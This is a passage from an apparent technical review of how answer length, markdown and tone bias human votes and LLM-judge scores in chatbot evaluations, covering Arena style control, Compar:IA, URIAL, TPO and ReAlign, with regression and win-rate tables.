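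An answer one standard deviation ahead on all three kinds of markdown would win just over 55% of votes if the regression leaves out length, but just under 52% if it includes length. Including length therefore removes about two-thirds of the apparent effect of markdown. Leaving out markdown, by contrast, raises the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and the effects of markdown were "second order". That is a fair description of the coefficients, but markdown mattered more than length for some models' ranks:

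| Model | Uncontrolled rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length raised Claude 3 Opus by two places, and controlling for markdown raised it by eight. A model's shift depends on both the coefficient and how far the model's style differs from its opponents', and Claude 3 Opus presumably used little markdown. Ranks can also exaggerate small changes in score, since five models shared sixth place before the adjustment. Llama-3.1-405B stayed sixth overall and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts, although the post's summary lists it among the models that rise substantially.

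### Tone and emojis

The URIAL recipe includes a friendly opening, so it helps to know whether people reward tone as well as layout. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to Arena's regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash graded the tone of each model's answers from very negative to very positive and was told to ignore the conversation's topic.

Length again had by far the largest coefficient (0.238), followed by headings (0.029), lists (0.020) and bold text (0.014). The coefficient for emojis was practically zero (−0.004), whereas GPT-4 Turbo had preferred the version with emojis in 87% of Zhang and colleagues' edited pairs. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and a neutral one −0.026. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

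The raw win rates don't account for answer length or which model wrote each answer, and they make tone look far more important. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and vote for the one that does.

### Which ranking Arena publishes

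The April 2025 coefficients appear to be the latest that Arena's team has published as numbers. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 and plots the coefficients over time, describing them as "fairly stable". (LMArena is the company that grew out of the LMSYS project.)

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and doesn't call either version the default in its description of the data. Arena's *FAQ* mentions style control only as an extension of the rating method. LMArena has released the code behind its leaderboards, including the code for style control, so anyone can produce both versions from the public votes.

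Compar:IA, the French site whose votes Zilinskas and colleagues studied, turns style control on by default. On its live leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 ranked 47th without the control and first with it, while Mistral Medium ranked second without it and 28th with it. A rank from a site like this is hard to interpret without knowing whether style control was on.

### How well style predicts a vote

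Liu (2026) used the 140,000-conversation release to test how well style alone predicts the winner. The regression had 11 style features, including word count, bold text, bullets, sentence length and a flattery score. It ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was by far the strongest predictor. Bullets had a slightly negative coefficient, and flattery had no detectable effect.

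Much of the raw advantage of long answers seems to come from stronger models writing more. When Liu looked only at pairs of models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, the share of comparisons won by the longer answer fell to 58.5%, and the coefficient for word count fell by 76%.

A figure of 58.5% is far too low to support Liu's conclusion that between evenly matched models "formatting decides the winner". Liu argues that style still predicted the winner better than the models' identities did, at 53%. But identity was measured by win rate, so it was bound to predict little between models chosen for their nearly equal win rates. Two evenly matched models can also write answers of very different quality to the same question, and the better answer may well be longer.

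### Votes in an ordinary chat application

Arena's voters visit a website to compare models, whereas Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) used votes from people whom a chatbot application occasionally asked to choose between two answers during ordinary conversations. About 60% of them voted three times or fewer. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than its rival, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The remaining votes were presumably ties. These raw figures may partly reflect a tendency of better models to write more.

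In Scale's regression, answers tended to win if they were longer, used more markdown or took longer to load. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for markdown moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale had used each model's raw output, and o3 often returned plain text. This is a good reason to control for style even if formatting helps readers, because a developer could have asked o3 for markdown with one line of instructions.

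The strangest result is that, other things being equal, users preferred the answer that took longer to appear. Scale suggests that they associate a longer wait with more thorough work, but adds that the regression may have missed some other cause. Hardly anyone wants to wait, so the coefficient for loading time probably includes the effect of something else, such as the quality of answers that take longer to produce. The same could be true of the coefficients for length and markdown.

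### Overlapping features in the French votes

The Compar:IA votes show how much these estimates depend on what else is in the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues first fitted each formatting feature alone, then fitted them all together, and finally added length and several measures of vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The figures are changes in the odds of winning for a lead of one standard deviation, always after accounting for which models wrote the answers:

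| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |

The figure for lists shrinks by nine-tenths, and the last value isn't statistically significant. The last column uses 127,092 votes instead of 137,113, but that makes little difference. Vocabulary variety, measured in a way that hardly depends on length, had a coefficient of +16.8%, larger than that of any formatting feature. Although it is as much a matter of style as bold text, no one has proposed controlling AlpacaEval scores for it.

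Bold text has a larger coefficient than length here, unlike on Arena. This difference may reflect how the regressions were set up more than what French voters prefer. When Zilinskas and colleagues added only length to the formatting features, length had the largest coefficient, as it did on Arena. Its coefficient shrank once they included the language measures, which overlap with length. They also used the plain difference between two answers, while LMSYS used the relative difference, so the coefficient sizes aren't comparable.

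Length mattered more among shorter answers, where an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. The median answer had 691 tokens. Answers in the URIAL and RIDE studies were well below that, mostly averaging between 150 and 280 words. If other people judge as those voters did, restyled demonstrations changed length in the range where it most affects preferences.

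### Ratings of two answers from the same model

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people said they valued in an AI's answers with how they rated actual ones. It includes comparisons between two answers from the same model, which rule out differences in ability between models. In the first turn of a conversation, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the order of the answers, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with a rating 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with one 2.14 points lower. Length had the strongest association of any feature, but the survey of people's priorities didn't include it.

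In later turns, participants rated two samples from the same model. The weights from the first turn predicted the preferred sample in 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, slightly better than chance. The weight on length was smaller, at 1.84, but still clearly positive, so participants tended to prefer longer answers even when the same model wrote both. They may have preferred the fuller answer rather than length itself, because two samples from one model can differ in what they cover.

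The weight on length was higher for long prompts and for controversial topics. This favours the explanation that people wanted thorough answers to big questions over the explanation that they simply liked long text.

### Lawyers and reversed lengths

*JudgmentBench* comes closest to an experiment on length with human readers. In it, 51 practising lawyers assessed legal work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality, and they preferred the output intended to be better 66.9% of the time. Lawyers who had taken part earlier also made 300 comparisons of pairs with the lengths reversed, in which a new version of the weaker output was the longer one.

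To estimate the role of length, the study assumes that being longer helps the better output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. If $q$ is the part of its lead that comes from everything else and $l$ is the part that goes with length, then:

- lead in the original pairs: $q + l$
- lead in the reversed pairs: $q - l$

The estimated share of length, $l/(q+l)$, is about 66%. So $l$ is nearly twice $q$, and the lead in the reversed pairs must be negative. This means the lawyers tended to prefer the weaker output when it was the longer one.

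The lawyers also scored outputs against criteria that legal experts had written for each task. The output with the higher intended quality scored higher only 54.2% of the time. If two-thirds of the 16.9-point lead in the direct comparisons was associated with length, removing that share would leave a win rate of about 56%, close to the 54.2% from the criteria. The comparison is rough because the estimate of length's share (66%) comes from a subset of the pairs.

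The 66% is not necessarily a measure of bias among the lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. A longer version of a weak legal memo may be better because it has room for exceptions and further arguments. However, the lawyers took a median of only 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison, against 4.7 minutes to score an output against the criteria, and according to the study, they may have saved time by favouring the longer output.

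### Errors that raters don't notice

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws, including factual errors, bad grammar and excessive brevity. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

A very short answer may be useless, so it can be reasonable to prefer a fuller one with a small mistake. In the second part of the study, Wu and Aji replaced the single overall verdict with separate ratings for different aspects, including accuracy. This significantly improved the language models' evaluations, especially on factual accuracy, but not those of the crowd workers. If the crowd workers had noticed the errors but given them little weight, a separate question about accuracy should have helped. They probably missed the errors, since finding a false date in a fluent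 paragraph takes more knowledge or time than seeing that an answer is short.

Lin and colleagues' use of separate scores for URIAL may have made GPT-4's factuality scores more trustworthy than an overall verdict would have been, but the same form might not have helped hurried human raters much.

### Is a shared preference a bias?

People who can't check the facts may use length and layout as a shortcut. Wu and Aji's results fit that explanation, as does the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations raised people's confidence without being more accurate. Some of the Compar:IA votes also fit. Bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single exchange, but only 7.4% higher odds when they voted after several. People who have talked to both models for longer have more than appearance to judge by. But they also chose to continue, so they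 may have had different questions or standards from the start.

The other reading is that structure helps people read, so style is part of an answer's quality. Nathan Lambert defends this view in *Style and information*, a chapter of his Manning book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training of models on people's preferences. Critics have dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer". Lambert replies that style is inseparable from the information it carries, and that people also value it for its own sake, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He attributes Llama 3's high Arena scores to its more entertaining personality, and he counts making a model more fun to use as "delivered value" even if the training does nothing else.

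That argument is convincing for qualities that people enjoy. If people like a cheerful tone, a cheerful answer gives them something they want, and no further test is needed. The argument is weaker for length and headings, which people may take as signs of care or accuracy. A reader who wrongly trusts an answer more because it is long gains nothing from the length.

Voters seem to distinguish, at least roughly, between formatting that suits the task and formatting that doesn't. In the Compar:IA data, bold text was associated with higher odds of winning when users asked for advice (+38.9%) or explanations (+26.7%), but not when they asked for translations (−11.8%, with an interval that includes zero). Code blocks helped in answers to coding requests and hurt in writing tasks. These figures are tentative because Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules that they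 hadn't validated.

The figures behind Zilinskas and colleagues' comparison with tests of ability also fit this reading. Across 38 models, the raw Compar:IA ranking correlated at 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.70 after the control for formatting and 0.64 after the full control. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within the margin of error, but we would expect the correlation to rise if style control mainly removed a distraction from ability.

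Whether a preference that judges share with people counts as a bias depends on what the score is for. If an LLM judge is supposed to predict how people will vote, it should favour length and lists as much as people do. It is biased only if it favours them more, as four of Soumik's five judges did with markdown in a small comparison with two people. If the score is supposed to measure accuracy or usefulness, agreement with voters doesn't rule out bias, because the voters may have made the same mistake. The URIAL and RIDE papers describe their gains as better alignment, which covers both purposes. A gain from longer answers could accurately reflect how much more people like them and still overstate how much more useful they are.

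### What votes can't separate

Arena's regression controls for which model wrote each answer, so a strong model's general advantage isn't counted as an effect of its long answers. But as in AlpacaEval's regression, the estimated effect of length still includes the effects of other things that make an individual answer both longer and better. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where a model that works through the steps writes more and is also more likely to be right.

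Refusals probably distort the coefficients in the same direction. They are usually short, contain no lists and lose votes. Arena's published regressions have no term for refusals, so part of the penalty for refusing can end up in the coefficients for length and lists.

More votes won't show whether people are right to prefer one length or format over another. LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown, but even the experiment that Zilinskas and colleagues call for would only show which version people prefer. Researchers would also have to measure what readers get from each version, such as how quickly they find the fact they need and how often they notice a planted error.

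## Restyled demonstrations scored with length control

Lin and colleagues published no length-controlled scores for URIAL, and Hua and colleagues published none for RIDE. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, by Hao Zhao and three colleagues at EPFL (May 2024, last revised April 2025), reports URIAL's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline. URIAL scored well above a prompt with no examples, but below a prompt with a few examples picked at random from another dataset. On MT-Bench, most of URIAL's apparent benefit seems to have come from a setting unrelated to style.

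### URIAL at equal length

The table gives controlled win rates in per cent. The ± figures are standard deviations over three runs.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92 | 2.99 |
| URIAL's three | 8.22 | 7.28 |
| One random SkillMix example | 11.98 ± 0.7 | 8.66 ± 2.7 |
| Three random SkillMix examples | 12.50 ± 1.3 | 11.56 ± 0.6 |
| Ten random SkillMix examples | 14.86 ± 0.4 | 15.11 ± 1.9 |
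| Fifty random SkillMix examples | 13.80 ± 0.7 | 15.49 ± 0.8 |

URIAL nearly tripled the win rate for Mistral and multiplied it by 2.4 for Llama. The regression suggests that length alone doesn't explain this advantage over the bare model. Lin and colleagues had rated base models with URIAL about level with tuned ones, but at equal length these two would still lose more than nine in ten comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo.

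URIAL also fell behind tuning on newer models. In the first version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues compared eight base models using URIAL with their tuned counterparts on the opening questions of MT-Bench, without length control. URIAL was ahead only on Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. On Llama-3-8B, URIAL scored 6.84 out of 10, while the tuned model scored 8.29.

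The URIAL prompt that Zhao and colleagues print differs slightly from the one described earlier. It keeps the renewable-energy answer, but the other two examples are a maths word problem and instructions for deep-frying a turkey, and none of the three is a refusal.

SkillMix contains 4,000 questions and answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from random combinations of skills. The answers already have an assistant's layout, although nobody restyled them for use in a prompt. One answer, on teaching digital skills to older people, has seven numbered sections with headings. A single random SkillMix example improved Mistral more than the full URIAL prompt did, and using more than ten examples had no clear benefit for either model.

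SkillMix may have better answers, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples, wrote the baseline answers and judged the results, so a model that imitates SkillMix is imitating its judge's writing. Length control doesn't remove the judge's preference for a familiar style or GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for bold text.

The table lacks the most useful comparison, a row for plain examples, so readers can't separate the effect of restyling from the effect of giving any sensible examples.

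### Decoding settings as a rival cause

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and decoding settings determine how the program picks one. URIAL's code always picks the most probable token and applies a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Without such a penalty, a base model can get stuck repeating the same sentence.

In the first version of the paper, bare Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 2.93 on MT-Bench's opening questions, and the same model with URIAL scored 6.99. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues added experiments on decoding. The bare model scored 6.52 with URIAL's decoding settings, which reduced URIAL's lead from 4.06 points to 0.47. If decoding was the only difference between the two measurements of the bare model, it explains nearly 90% of the original lead.

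If Lin and colleagues ran their no-example baseline without the penalty, part of the full-point gap for Llama-2-70B could have the same cause. Their gains over plain examples are less likely to be affected, because every prompt with examples presumably ran with the same settings.

The near-tie on MT-Bench is harder to reconcile with AlpacaEval, where the bare model's controlled win rate was only about a third of URIAL's. Decoding settings shouldn't be the reason, since they were the same for all base models, according to the appendix. The prompt might be, because Zhao and colleagues don't specify whether the no-example prompt contained URIAL's general instructions or only the question. If it contained only the question, the gain from 2.92% to 8.22% includes the effect of those instructions. The benchmarks also score answers differently, so adequate but slightly clumsy answers can earn 6.5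 out of 10 on MT-Bench and still lose to GPT-4 Turbo almost every time on AlpacaEval.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, found further evidence that a base model needs little help to behave like an assistant. They wrote three rules that adjust Llama-2-7B's probabilities as it writes:

- The longer the answer gets, the more likely the model is to stop.
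- Any token already in the answer becomes less likely.
- Fifteen chosen tokens become more or less likely throughout. "I" and "We", for example, become less likely, because base models often used them to begin a mistaken refusal.

The opponent was the same model fine-tuned on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 questions and answers. Against it, the base model's length-controlled win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4% with the rules, although its prompt contained no examples. Leaving out the stopping rule reduced the rate to 10.4%, leaving out the repetition rule to 14.3%, and leaving out the token changes to 16.3%. A good part of the gap between a base model and a usable one therefore comes from failing to stop in time and repeating itself. These rates can't be compared with URIAL's 8.22%, because a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B is a far weaker opponent than GPT-4 Turbo. The answers also weren't especially good.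 Hewitt and colleagues print three and consider only one, on the rules of kickball, really good.

Zhao and colleagues fed Mistral 25 SkillMix answers token by token, with and without URIAL in the prompt, and compared its predictions for the next token. The predictions differed substantially for the first few tokens of an answer and hardly at all after that. So once an answer has begun in the right way, the model without URIAL's examples continues much as it would with them. The opening still matters, because "Hello! Certainly!" leads to a different answer from a repetition of the question. After fine-tuning, by contrast, the predictions differed throughout the answer.

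### A better judge score that doesn't carry over

Zhao and colleagues also tried to improve URIAL by search. They added each of 100 SkillMix examples to the prompt in turn, kept the one that gave the highest MT-Bench score, and then looked for a fifth and a sixth example in the same way. MT-Bench does not control for length, so the length-controlled win rates show whether the improvement also appears on a test that does.

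| Prompt | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, controlled win rate | Llama, MT-Bench | Llama, controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL | 7.00 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 7.28 |
| URIAL and one found example | 7.52 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 8.61 |
| URIAL and two found examples | 7.47 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 8.16 |
| URIAL and three found examples | 7.43 | 8.55 | 7.81 | 8.19 |

For Mistral, one extra example raised the MT-Bench score by half a point and lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.69 percentage points. For Llama, both rose. The first version of the paper shows the same pattern for Mistral with examples from a different dataset, Evol-Instruct. There, the first added example raised the MT-Bench score from 6.99 to 7.46 and lowered the win rate from 8.09% to 7.91%.

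The search itself is enough to explain this. MT-Bench has only 80 opening questions, and the best of 100 candidates on those questions must have scored well partly by luck and partly because it suited those particular questions. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for the search than for the final scores, which helps a little, but the questions were the same. The fall in the win rate could also be chance, since an ordinary win rate near 8% on 805 questions has a standard error of up to about one point. Length is a possible explanation too, but not a necessary one. The extra example might have made Mistral's answers longer, which MT-Bench's judge would have rewarded and AlpacaEval's regression would have adjusted for.

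They also tried the examples found with Evol-Instruct on two other models, a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and the much larger Mixtral-8x22B. Across all 15 comparisons between URIAL and a searched prompt, the MT-Bench score and the controlled win rate moved in opposite directions six times. Many of the changes are tiny, but this is poor agreement for two measures that are both meant to measure instruction following. A half-point gain on MT-Bench after a search on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence of improvement elsewhere, regardless of how much length contributed.

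### Swapping the answers

If restyled demonstrations work through their style, they should still work when the answers are wrong but in the right style. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Mistral by keeping the questions in the prompt and changing the answers. The scores are for MT-Bench's opening questions, without length control. The six-example prompt includes three examples found by search.

| Answers paired with the questions | Three examples | Six examples |
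|---|---|---|
| The correct ones | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 5.35 |
| None | 5.90 | 5.97 |
| The same answers, each moved to the next question | 5.04 | 1.80 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 1.74 |

When the three examples were given answers to other questions of the same kind, such as a different coding problem, the content was wrong but the format was still suitable, and the score fell by 0.75 points. With answers to a different kind of question, the format was wrong too, and the score fell by 2.86 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content and, especially, correct style matter.

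The fourth row complicates this. Shifting URIAL's answers by one question keeps every greeting, list and closing offer, yet the score fell by almost two points, more than it did with borrowed answers of the right kind. URIAL's own style is evidently not enough when the answer about turkeys follows the question about renewable energy. The score seems to depend on whether each answer looks like a plausible reply to its question. An answer of a different kind is less plausible as well as different in style, so the test can't isolate the effect of style.

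All the prompts with altered answers also scored below the 6.52 that the bare model reached with URIAL's decoding settings. If that is the right baseline, the table mostly shows how much bad examples hurt performance and gives little evidence of how much good ones help.

Removing the *questions* does much less harm than mismatching them. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the questions from a four-example version of URIAL and ran it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. On the 1,000 questions of Lin and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored the answers-only prompt about the same as the full prompt on all six aspects, and much higher than a prompt with no examples. Removing the questions may do less harm because an answer shown alone can't contradict its question. The result also supports the idea that the examples mainly demonstrate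 what an answer looks like. *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (2024) also identifies the examples as the crucial part of such prompts.

An and colleagues didn't control these scores for length, but they did so when comparing models fine-tuned on answers alone with models fine-tuned on the same answers and their questions. For Gemma-2-9B, the answers-only models had an average length-controlled win rate of 40.0% (50% would be parity). Hewitt and colleagues got 43.3% in a similar experiment with Llama-2-7B.

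Formatting may explain part of the remaining gap. When An and colleagues read losing answers, they sometimes found that the winner was better formatted. In one example, two models were asked for common topics in computer science job interviews. One wrote a numbered list and the other put its topics in a sentence. The judge preferred the list, which may well be the better answer to a brainstorming question.

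Style may also matter less in training than in a prompt. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B only on poems, and it won 22.9% of comparisons with the LIMA-tuned model, up from 2.4% before fine-tuning, mostly by answering ordinary questions normally. Fine-tuning on maths word problems gave a win rate of 23.7%. Only fine-tuning on chess games failed, with a win rate of 2.1%, because the model then answered almost everything with chess moves.

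### Why the surviving share is unknown for URIAL

Calculating the share of the gain that remains after length control also requires the raw gain, but Zhao and colleagues give only length-controlled win rates in their tables. They don't list answer lengths either, so there is no way to estimate the raw rates.

Length control may even have increased URIAL's gain. When Hua and colleagues tested URIAL on AlpacaEval's questions, its answers were much shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, and models with short answers usually score higher under the control. A base model given no examples may write very long answers. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, before any adaptation, averaged 6,223 characters per answer, about three times GPT-4 Turbo's length, and that its win rate was 5.81% raw and 3.44% controlled. That test used GPT-4o mini as the judge, and Zhao and colleagues' repetition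 penalty may have kept their base models' answers shorter. But if those answers were also very long, the control would have lowered the no-example score and raised URIAL's, so more than 100% of the raw gain would remain.

### Prompt-based methods with both win rates

Later work on prompts for base models has mostly reported only ratings. *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (2024), for example, compares its prompts with URIAL on Lin and colleagues' 1-to-5 test. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates for a method that improves answers without changing the model. The method uses no restyled demonstrations and starts from models with some tuning, so its results are only a rough guide to URIAL's.

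In this method, called TPO, the model writes five answers to a question and a reward model scores them. The model then explains why the best answer beat the worst, turns the explanation into advice, and writes five new answers that follow it. After two such rounds, the user gets the answer with the highest score. In one of the paper's examples, about universities for robotics, the explanation praises an answer for listing five universities and faults another for naming only one, and advice of that kind tends to make answers longer.

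In the table, DPO is direct preference optimisation, with preferred and rejected answers that the same reward model chose.

| Starting model | Method | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | TPO, two rounds | 16.8 → 40.5 | 27.8 → 33.0 | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | TPO, two rounds, other reward model | 16.8 → 39.5 | 27.8 → 33.2 | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | TPO, five rounds of 20 answers | 16.8 → 55.7 | 27.8 → 37.8 | 26% |
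| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | DPO training | 16.8 → 23.1 | 27.8 → 32.3 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | TPO, two rounds | 34.9 → 48.5 | 36.9 → 39.1 | 16% |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | TPO, two rounds | 38.5 → 60.5 | 45.7 → 53.4 | 35% |

Only a sixth to a third of TPO's gain remained after length control. The control also reversed one of the paper's headline comparisons. The SFT model with two rounds of TPO beat Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, by 40.5% to 34.9% on raw win rate but lost by 33.0% to 36.9% on controlled win rate. Li, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this exception. The SFT model moved ahead on controlled win rate only with five rounds of 20 answers, and by less than a percentage point.

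DPO and TPO had almost the same length-controlled win rate, 32.3% and 33.0%, although TPO's raw rate was 17 points higher. Controlling for length therefore removed nearly all of TPO's advantage, and its two rounds of criticism and revision did about as well as DPO's training on the reward model's choices.

The shares could be too low, because the regression can attribute gains from completeness to length, as it seems to have done with Hu et al.'s quality prompt. TPO's advice resembles that prompt, and some of the improvement it brings is real, since the SFT model's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 61.8% to 71.2%. But the shares could also be too high, because the control doesn't adjust for markdown. Most of these rows used the reward model FsfairX, which strongly favoured bold text in Zhang and colleagues' test, so TPO may have been selecting for formatting that AlpacaEval's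 judge also favours.

In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025), a prompt made answers shorter instead of longer. The prompt gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of 5 or 10 principles extracted from people's or models' preferences. The model's raw win rate against its ordinary answers fell, but its length-controlled win rate stayed level with 10 principles and rose clearly with 5. The share of the raw gain that survives length control is meaningless here because there was no raw gain.

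## Reformatted training data

Researchers can also restyle the answers they use to train a model. One method, ReAlign, raised win rates on AlpacaEval by 1.4 to 4.0 percentage points, but these win rates were not length-controlled, and the judge tends to favour long answers. ReAlign also made models clearly better at school arithmetic, which a program scores, so a judge's preferences can't affect the result. Other teams have rewritten training answers too, but only one of the studies below gives win rates both with and without length control. In its cleanest comparison, 44% of the gain remained after length control with one judge, and there was almost no gain with the other judge even before length control.

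### How ReAlign rewrites an answer

*Reformatted Alignment* (2024) describes the method, which reformats the answers in an existing dataset and leaves the questions unchanged. The ReAlign team first divided requests into 46 types, such as emails, code correction and maths puzzles, and wrote a format for each by hand. The format for a maths puzzle asks for a brief analysis, a list of steps, a second list that explains them, the result and a conclusion. A fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B sorts the questions into types. It classified 78% of test questions correctly, so some answers get a format meant for another type.

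For five types that depend on facts, such as fact-checking and how-to questions, a program then searches Google and keeps the top five results as evidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo receives the question, the original answer, the format and any evidence, with instructions to change the layout but not the meaning, and to copy the original answer if the format doesn't suit the question. Stories, poems and several other types skip this rewriting step.

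Finally, filters restore the original answer where the rewriting probably failed. They reject a rewrite if it is less than half as long as the original, if only one of the two contains code, or if it loses the correct result of an exam answer.

Reformatting can also add content. One training question is whether it is true that a robotic vacuum can clean both carpets and hard floors. The original answer was "True." The new answer is a paragraph that mentions cleaning schedules and smartphones, names a popular Roomba model, and warns that such machines may lack the power to deep-clean a carpet. The process also favours longer answers, because GPT-3.5 wrote two versions of each and the team kept the longer one.

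### Win rates with GPT-3.5 as the judge

The team fine-tuned two base models on the original and the reformatted versions of three datasets. Open-Platypus has about 25,000 questions, mainly on science and logic. No Robots has 10,000 examples written by human annotators, and Alpaca has 52,000 that an older OpenAI model generated. The win rates are in per cent:

| Training data | Answers changed | Tokens per training answer | LLaMA-2-13B win rate | Mistral-7B win rate |
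|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | 28.5% | 225 → 207 | 55.71 → 58.20 | 59.63 → 61.33 |
| No Robots | 15.9% | 212 → 212 | 44.25 → 48.13 | 44.22 → 48.26 |
| Alpaca | 29.9% | 66 → 72 | 46.08 → 49.19 | 51.24 → 52.67 |

A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so each gain is uncertain on its own. But all six results were gains, and chance probably doesn't explain all of them.

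Longer training answers might explain the gains for Alpaca, but they can't explain those for Open-Platypus and No Robots, where the average answer got shorter or stayed the same length. Only about 30% of Alpaca's answers changed, so an average rise of 7 tokens across the dataset means the rewritten answers grew by roughly 23 tokens on average, about a third of the average answer's length.

The judge, however, reads the models' own answers, and *Reformatted Alignment* doesn't report how long those are. Han's experiment showed that the length of the training answers is a poor predictor of the length of a model's own answers. The team also didn't control for markdown, although many of the formats require lists and headings.

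GPT-3.5, which the team chose because GPT-4 cost too much, was also a risky judge because it nearly always failed Zheng and colleagues' repeated-list test. Results from other judges were less consistent. For the LLaMA model trained on Open-Platypus, the score from Auto-J, an open judge model that rates single answers, fell from 4.93 to 4.81, and the MT-Bench score from GPT-4 fell from 5.94 to 5.88. Neither score fell in the other five cases.

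### Formatting without retrieval

The team also averaged four tests into an overall score. For LLaMA-2-13B trained on Open-Platypus, ReAlign raised this score from 6.18 to 6.24. Without the search results, the score stayed at 6.18, so formatting alone did not improve it. The model's factual accuracy score still rose from 5.1 to 5.3 without the search results, and reached 5.5 with them.

This result is awkward for a method based on reformatting, but the test is weak. A difference of 0.06 could appear or disappear by chance, and it was the smallest of the six overall gains. The same model gained 0.21 with No Robots and 0.27 with Alpaca, so the test would have been more informative on those datasets, but the team didn't repeat it there.

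In *Reformatted Alignment*, a version of Alpaca with 5% reformatted answers produced 67% of the gain from the full version, in which 29.9% were reformatted. The full gain was 0.27 on a score of 5.17, so the 5% version gained about 0.18 points, or 3 to 4%. The abstract describes this as a 67% boost in general alignment ability from only 5% of the reformatted data. The result suggests that a few examples are enough to teach a new layout, as they were to teach Zhang and colleagues' reward model a preference for lists.

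### More ties from people than from GPT-4

The team separately tested whether reformatting made answers easier to read, as better layout should. People and GPT-4 compared answers from models trained on the original and the reformatted data, using general questions with little maths or code. The team told GPT-4 to judge clarity, format and ease of understanding, and to ignore length. Answers from the models trained on reformatted data were rated more readable for all three datasets. The largest improvement in GPT-4's ratings was 18.7%, for Open-Platypus.

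People declared more ties than GPT-4 did. The team suggest that GPT-4 may have judged the surface format and ignored content and deeper structure, while people read more carefully. If that is right, the same doubt applies to the AlpacaEval win rates, because they come from a weaker judge. But people may also have noticed the better layout and decided it made no real difference.

Two answers from another of the team's tests show how that could happen. The task is to find the total cost of five books at \$20, three at \$30 and two at \$45. The original model writes an equation and simplifies it line by line, while the model trained on reformatted data uses a numbered list with one item for each kind of book. Both get \$280. The list is tidier, but few readers would struggle with either answer.

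### A gain in arithmetic that no judge can inflate

The strongest result for ReAlign comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The team reformatted every training answer, and a program marked a test answer correct if its last number matched the key. Accuracy rose from 46.77% to 56.63% for LLaMA-2-13B, and from 57.62% to 62.47% for Mistral-7B. When the team trained the models on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K, accuracy rose by about 10 points for both.

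The original GSM8K answers already end with the result on its own line, so the new layout probably gains no advantage from grading only the last number. It may even lower scores. In one reformatted puzzle in the paper, the answer is 112, but the last number in the closing sentence is 500.

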